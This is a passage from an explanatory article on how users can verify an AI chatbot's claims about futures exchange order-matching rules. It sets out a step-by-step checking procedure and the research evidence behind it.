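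An analyst can use trades to test the queue rule. Suppose an implied offer of 5 is already in the September book when an ordinary offer of 3 arrives at the same price, and a trader then buys 2 contracts. Under CME's first-in, first-out rule for futures, the ordinary offer falls to 1 and the implied offer stays at 5. If offers traded strictly by arrival time, the implied offer would trade first and fall to 3. The analyst needs several clean examples, because an unrelated change in the December or spread book could also alter the implied quantity.

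Most users don't have the paid data or the software for this, but they can use the examples in the exchange's documentation as a small test set. They can enter the source orders into their own calculation and check that it gives the published result.

### A procedure for users

These steps put the quick checks before the slow ones:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** Each should be short enough to be simply right or wrong. "CME publishes two implied levels and ranks them by arrival time" contains two claims.
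2. **Mark the specific claims.** Look for exact numbers, names, dates, exceptions and citations, especially late in the answer. Note which ones can be calculated and which record somebody's choice. If the decision at hand does not depend on a claim, delete it instead of checking it.
3. **Repeat the question.** Ask about each marked claim in several new conversations, without including the detail from the original answer. Reject or look up anything that changes. Do not treat agreement as confirmation.
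4. **Open the sources.** Find the passage that supports the claim, then check its date, its exceptions and the case it applies to. If the model's source fails, search for the rule independently.
5. **Calculate or test.** Work through a small example by hand, or compare the claim with recorded data.
6. **Ask a practitioner.** Give them the remaining claims and a concrete case, such as two orders at the same price, and ask which trades first and how they know.

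The evidence is strongest for opening the sources, because HalluHard directly measured how often a real source fails to support a claim. There is also good evidence that asking the same question repeatedly exposes many inventions but misses errors the model makes consistently. Checking by calculation needs no experimental support when the claim follows from the definition of the instruments.

Hallucination researchers routinely split answers into claims, but they do it mainly to measure models, and it is less clear how much it helps an ordinary reader. The advice to start with specific claims that appear late in an answer is inferred from studies of where errors occur. The order of the steps and the advice to ask a practitioner are judgement calls. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure. A user who already has a page of documentation open should go straight to it.

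### When no public source exists

A user who cannot find a source for a claim should treat its truth as unknown, however often the model repeats it. The claim may still be true, because many working rules are correct but unpublished.

ICE's published questions and answers, for example, do not cover whether implied bids trade against implied offers. A programmer who needs to know could ask the exchange, which can give an authoritative answer and say whether it applies to every product. Recorded data might also help. If implied bids and offers repeatedly remain at prices where ordinary orders would trade, that suggests that ICE, like CME, does not match them with each other, although a period without such cases would prove nothing.

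A practitioner's answer needs some checking too, since even specialists confuse implied bids with implied offers. The answer carries more weight if the practitioner can point to an exchange notice or a trade they have seen. Two people who learned the rule from the same colleague count as one source.

If none of this settles the question, the programmer can write software that works under either rule, or record the assumption and limit the loss if it is wrong. If neither is possible, they should not build anything that depends on the answer.
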